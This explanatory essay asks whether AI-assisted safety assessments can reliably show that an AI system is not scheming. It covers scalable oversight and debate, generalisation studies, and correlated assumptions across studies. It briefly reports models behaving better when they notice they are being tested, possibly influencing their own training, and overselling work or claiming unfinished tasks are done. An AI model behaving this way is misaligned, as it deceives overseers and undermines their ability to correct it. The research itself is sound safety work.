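McBride says no benchmark measures whether anyone, human or machine, can come up with ideas that contradict the consensus and turn out to be right. *Can AI Do Strategy?* recommends testing models on real decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Researchers could do this for unconventional strategies by recording proposals from models and executives now and checking in ten years how they turned out. Most of the proposals would probably fail or never be tried, so the comparison would need many from each group.

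## Judging whether an AI system is safe: when the parts do not add up

A developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may learn of the mistake only after the system has done serious harm. The developer bases that conclusion on what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that a new system isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The assessment could be a formal report, a collection of test results or one expert's opinion.

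Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps with the safety research on the next. At first people choose the research directions and write the safety assessments, and agents gradually take over both jobs. For this to work, the assessments must be calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 of the systems given a 1% chance of scheming are in fact scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents aren't scheming, but argue that the plan could still fail because agents can produce convincing but wrong research without trying to sabotage anything.

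### Why nobody can wait for the answer

Later experiments usually expose scientists' mistakes, as they did with the aether, though less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. If a safety assessment is overconfident, the experiment that would expose the mistake is releasing a dangerous system.

Past outcomes don't help much, since earlier systems were less capable and couldn't have done the same harm. Simulations can mislead because a model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports early signs of this at Anthropic, where Leike works, although the company's best guess is that it explains little of the recent improvement in its models' behaviour.

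Researchers therefore measure proxies. They run honesty tests, read a model's internal activity with probes, and study "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to misbehave. Someone then has to decide what the results imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

### Why reviewers' approval is a poor reward

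A developer could ask experts to review the research and reward the agents for whatever the experts approve. But this teaches the agents to avoid only the errors that the experts notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and the experts catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. The work now contains half as many errors, but the experts catch only 18% of them, down from 50%, even though they are as skilled as before.

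Agents may make some errors that are unlike the ones people make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it. Agents can also write papers much faster than people can read them, and the argument that a superhuman system is safe might be too hard for anyone to follow.

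### Training on an easier task

Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives to training on approval. One is to train agents on a related task that people can grade and rely on the skill carrying over to the original task.

In one example, the agent's task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The agent is trained to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, which a program can grade because the results are known. This training might help the agent design experiments, because an agent that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest.

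But the agent may learn something much narrower. Suppose an evaluation counts a model's false answers to factual questions. An agent could predict the results by learning which facts the model doesn't know, but that would be little help in judging whether the model lies when it has something to gain. The training task is therefore no better than the evaluations it comes from.

It is also hard to confirm that the skill has carried over. Someone would have to grade the experiments the agent designs, and if people could do that reliably, they could use those grades as the reward. The alternatives are a theory of how models generalise that can predict the result, or a better way of grading the real task.

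In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a partial check on how a model will do on problems people can't grade. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 will also cope with level 3. The check fails if the model is scheming, because it could behave well only on the levels people can grade.

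Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on ordinary questions, with mixed results. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that training a model to answer easy problems didn't necessarily help it answer harder ones, but that a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them, could be trained on easy problems and still score answers to harder ones well. That would be useful here, because a grader trained where people know the answers might still work where they don't.

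*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed test with less encouraging results. The researchers ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of models had answered them, and divided each benchmark into ten groups from easiest to hardest. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups and less as the gap in difficulty grew, and it sometimes made a model worse. Human measures of difficulty, such as the school year in which students meet a question, mostly had little to do with how hard the questions were for models. Someone who picks "easy" safety questions for training may therefore misjudge which ones are easy for a model.

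The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 easier problems and found that every method except plain imitation improved their scores on harder ones, with reinforcement learning doing best. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to spot easily detected faults in code and tested them on subtler ones. Imitation made one model worse, while training on comparisons between better and worse answers helped the skill carry over.

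However, when the 2026 study presented the same procedures in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or even negative. Going from predicting an evaluation's results to designing a new evaluation changes the kind of task as well as its difficulty. None of these experiments involved safety research, but they give little reason to expect, without testing it, that the benefit would carry over from one to the other.

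### Splitting the judgement into parts

The other option is to improve the grading by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and the three best-known proposals all date from 2018.

Recursive reward modelling uses AI systems to help people grade other AI systems. People first grade attempts at a simple task, a reward model learns to predict their grades, and an agent trains on those predictions. That agent then helps people grade attempts at a harder task. To grade a safety assessment, for example, a person might use one assistant to check the statistics, another to look for contradictory results and a third to summarise test conversations. People train each assistant on its own smaller job before relying on it.

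In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of a model, and combines the copies' answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly, instead of training it on grades. The improved model can answer harder sub-questions in the next round, so each round extends what the person and the model can answer together. An error in an early round can spread, because later answers build on earlier ones.

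In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Suppose one model claims that a new system was honest in all 500 test conversations. The judge has no time to read them all, but the other model can point to one in which the system lied, and the judge needs to read only that one. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

A dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that nobody can find the false step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

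The paper proves that an honest prover can always win if it finds a stable way of splitting the claim into parts that the debaters can solve. Stable means, roughly, that small errors in the estimates wouldn't change the conclusion. For example, a programmer who claims that her code works needs enough tests to make the claim likely even if the estimator has doubts about each one. The paper also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computing power as its opponent. These guarantees are strong, but somebody must first find a stable argument, and there may not be one for the claim that an AI system is safe.

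### Does debate help real judges?

In early tests on reading comprehension, judges were often no more accurate with debate than with simpler methods. Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an answer and the judge questions them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of these experiments. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

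*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the use of debate that matters most for training, in which a weaker judge decides whether to reward a stronger model's answer. It reports that hearing a critic's argument helped the judge. It also cites a 2025 experiment that compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in skill, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in all four contests as the stronger system improved.

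The outcome of a debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with model judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to about 79%, although chance could explain the drop. Both judges answered most questions correctly before the debate, so final accuracy alone is a poor measure of what the debate contributed. The study therefore recommends accounting for what judges believed beforehand.

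A competitive debate may also demand too much of a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%.

All these experiments need questions with known answers so that researchers can check whether the judges were right. Bowkis and colleagues think a safety assessment differs from such questions in two ways that existing protocols don't handle well.

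### Some parts still need judgement

A safety assessment might require judging how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a new system. The model organism misbehaves because researchers trained it to, whereas a new system might start scheming for different reasons. No short calculation can show how much this difference matters, and experts may disagree about it, as they did about research proposals. If they judge it wrongly, every assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too.

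The 2018 proposals assume that a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Even when that is not possible, splitting a question can help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Nobody knows how often they are in alignment research, and Carlsmith doubts that they always are. He thinks a huge team of ordinary online workers would do badly at evaluating new research in string theory, even with the task split into small pieces and AI systems debating the relevant points for them.

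### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also reach the wrong conclusion even when each of its parts is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the idea that training selects one of many characters a model learned from text. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading in the same way.

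For illustration, suppose that a safe system always passes each of ten studies and an unsafe one passes each a third of the time. Each pass is then three times as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, ten passes are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely if the system is safe. Someone who initially thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the odds that it is safe at about 59,000 to 1.

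Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that an unsafe system would then pass as easily as a safe one. An unsafe system can now pass all ten either by luck or because the assumption is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{ten passes} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{ten passes} \mid \text{unsafe})} = \frac{1}{0.8 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10} + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 5$$

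The odds fall to about 5 to 1, which leaves a one in six chance that the system is unsafe. The lucky passes add almost nothing to the bottom of the fraction, so the answer is very nearly 1 divided by 0.2. The table shows what would change it:

| Evidence | Odds that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 59,049 to 1 |
| Ten studies, 20% chance that their shared assumption is false | 5 to 1 |
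| Twenty such studies with the same assumption | 5 to 1 |
| Ten studies, 10% chance that their shared assumption is false | 10 to 1 |
| Ten studies with the 20% chance, plus one that doesn't need the assumption | 15 to 1 |

Ten more studies of the same kind add almost nothing here, but one study of a different kind triples the odds that the system is safe. The passes also raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%, because an unsafe system would probably have failed a study if the assumption were true. Agents that can easily produce hundreds of similar papers could therefore make an assessment look far stronger without making it much more reliable.

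The example is simpler than real research in that the assessor knows about the assumption and can put a number on it. Real assessors may not know which assumptions their evidence shares. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and reviewers may have the same blind spots.

Checking each pair of papers for overlap isn't enough, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. The same thing happens when two people each toss a fair coin. Consider three facts: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Knowing one of these reveals nothing about either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

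The dependencies can also change. For example, many papers might reasonably ignore the possibility that a model deliberately influences its own training. If a new agent learned to do this, all of those papers would become unreliable at once.

Debate works best on deductive arguments, where a false conclusion must rest on at least one false step and the honest debater can win by finding it. In the example, all ten papers could report their results and uncertainties correctly, so there would be no false step to find. The error would be in multiplying the ten results together. A debater could attack that calculation, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely the shared assumption is to be false, which is the kind of judgement debate was meant to make unnecessary. Geoffrey Irving, who led the original work on debate, co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper that raises these doubts.

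This problem has some partial remedies. An assessor could rely on a few important papers instead of hundreds, but would have to trust whoever chose them. Engineers who write safety arguments for other systems sometimes map how their pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a map can include only the dependencies somebody has noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would be the score. This is another attempt to make a fuzzy task checkable, and it would give people much less to read. But the score would measure only how well the new studies match the original research. If that research rests on a false assumption, the new studies could score highly by repeating it, and people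 would still have to notice the error.

### How much of the work is ordinary science?

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research reasonably well. He divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what that hypothesis predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing.

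People have a good record with normal science, which in his view includes much of alignment research. One of his examples is the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways. Researchers can test an explanation of that result by training another model. They can run such experiments much faster than biologists can, and they have full access to the model's internals.

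He would then use automated researchers to improve the methods for judging everything else. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach the same results using the model and an oversight method. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether the method helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests on tasks that only experts can judge. These tests are good ways to find methods that fail, but a method that passes still has to work on questions that no expert can judge, so this approach relies on transfer too.

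Commercial incentives should help, since companies want AI systems that can design products or plan cures for cancer, and that work is also hard to evaluate. But Carlsmith notes that mistakes there usually do less damage. If a bad judgement ruins a training run, the company can try again.

One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought that alignment research may be harder to automate than work on making AI more capable, however much effort people put into it. The commenter reasoned that capabilities work eventually faces an objective test, such as how much revenue the systems earn, whereas people have only their own fallible judgement to tell whether the systems are aligned.

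Carlsmith accepts part of this. He writes that even a safety case for a human-level automated researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His optimism about experiments therefore applies much more to the ten studies than to the combined estimate. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this conceptual work themselves for a human-level system, without major new ideas.

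### Aiming for a human-level researcher

Leike also thinks that a human-level system is the right target. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his view that checking is easier than producing also applies to alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he adds that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People could still read and understand the model's work, and if they are capable of aligning a superintelligence, the model should be too.

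He also points out that much of the field already has scores. Weak-to-strong training is scored by "performance gap recovered". Anthropic tests finished models with automated audits that, like Petri, are designed to provoke misbehavior. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.5, which behaved much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released about four months before it. Where there is no score, he suggests writing a rubric, training against it and fixing it until it is hard to game.

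Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design such measures. A flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relied on it, and people would be less likely to spot the flaw than if they had designed the measure themselves.

Leike says Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it had answers for don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. He doesn't think this has to stop automated research. Agents could try many ideas, people could pick out the interesting results, and other agents could repeat those experiments to confirm them. He adds that his team spends only a small fraction of its time on decisions based on research taste.

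Repeating an experiment guards against luck, but it doesn't help if every repetition relies on the same false assumption. Deciding whether to trust the final assessment might take only a few meetings after months of experiments, but that decision can matter more than all the rest of the work.

Improved audit scores are evidence of progress, but audits may miss less dramatic kinds of bad behaviour. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt reports that current models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. A model can resist every attempt to provoke it into blackmail and still misreport its work. Because a safety assessment would be built from models' reports of their own work, exaggeration could be a serious problem even if no model intends harm.

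A commenter on Leike's post warned that errors would be correlated in a field where copies of one model do most of the research. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and such a field would lose that protection. The commenter also argued that nobody can isolate the fuzzy judgements and check them separately. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so the judgements are spread through work that looks easy to verify.

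Leike agreed that correlated errors are a worry. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and change the agents' instructions to avoid them. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. That is probably true of any one of them, but small choices that are all biased in the same direction can change a conclusion. His reply also depends on people noticing the errors, and they are least likely to notice an assumption they share with the agents.

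Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would measure part of this. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. The results would show which kinds of error get past reviewers and which review methods catch the most. To test for the problem in the ten-study example, the first team would have to hide a single false assumption that many otherwise correct papers rely on.
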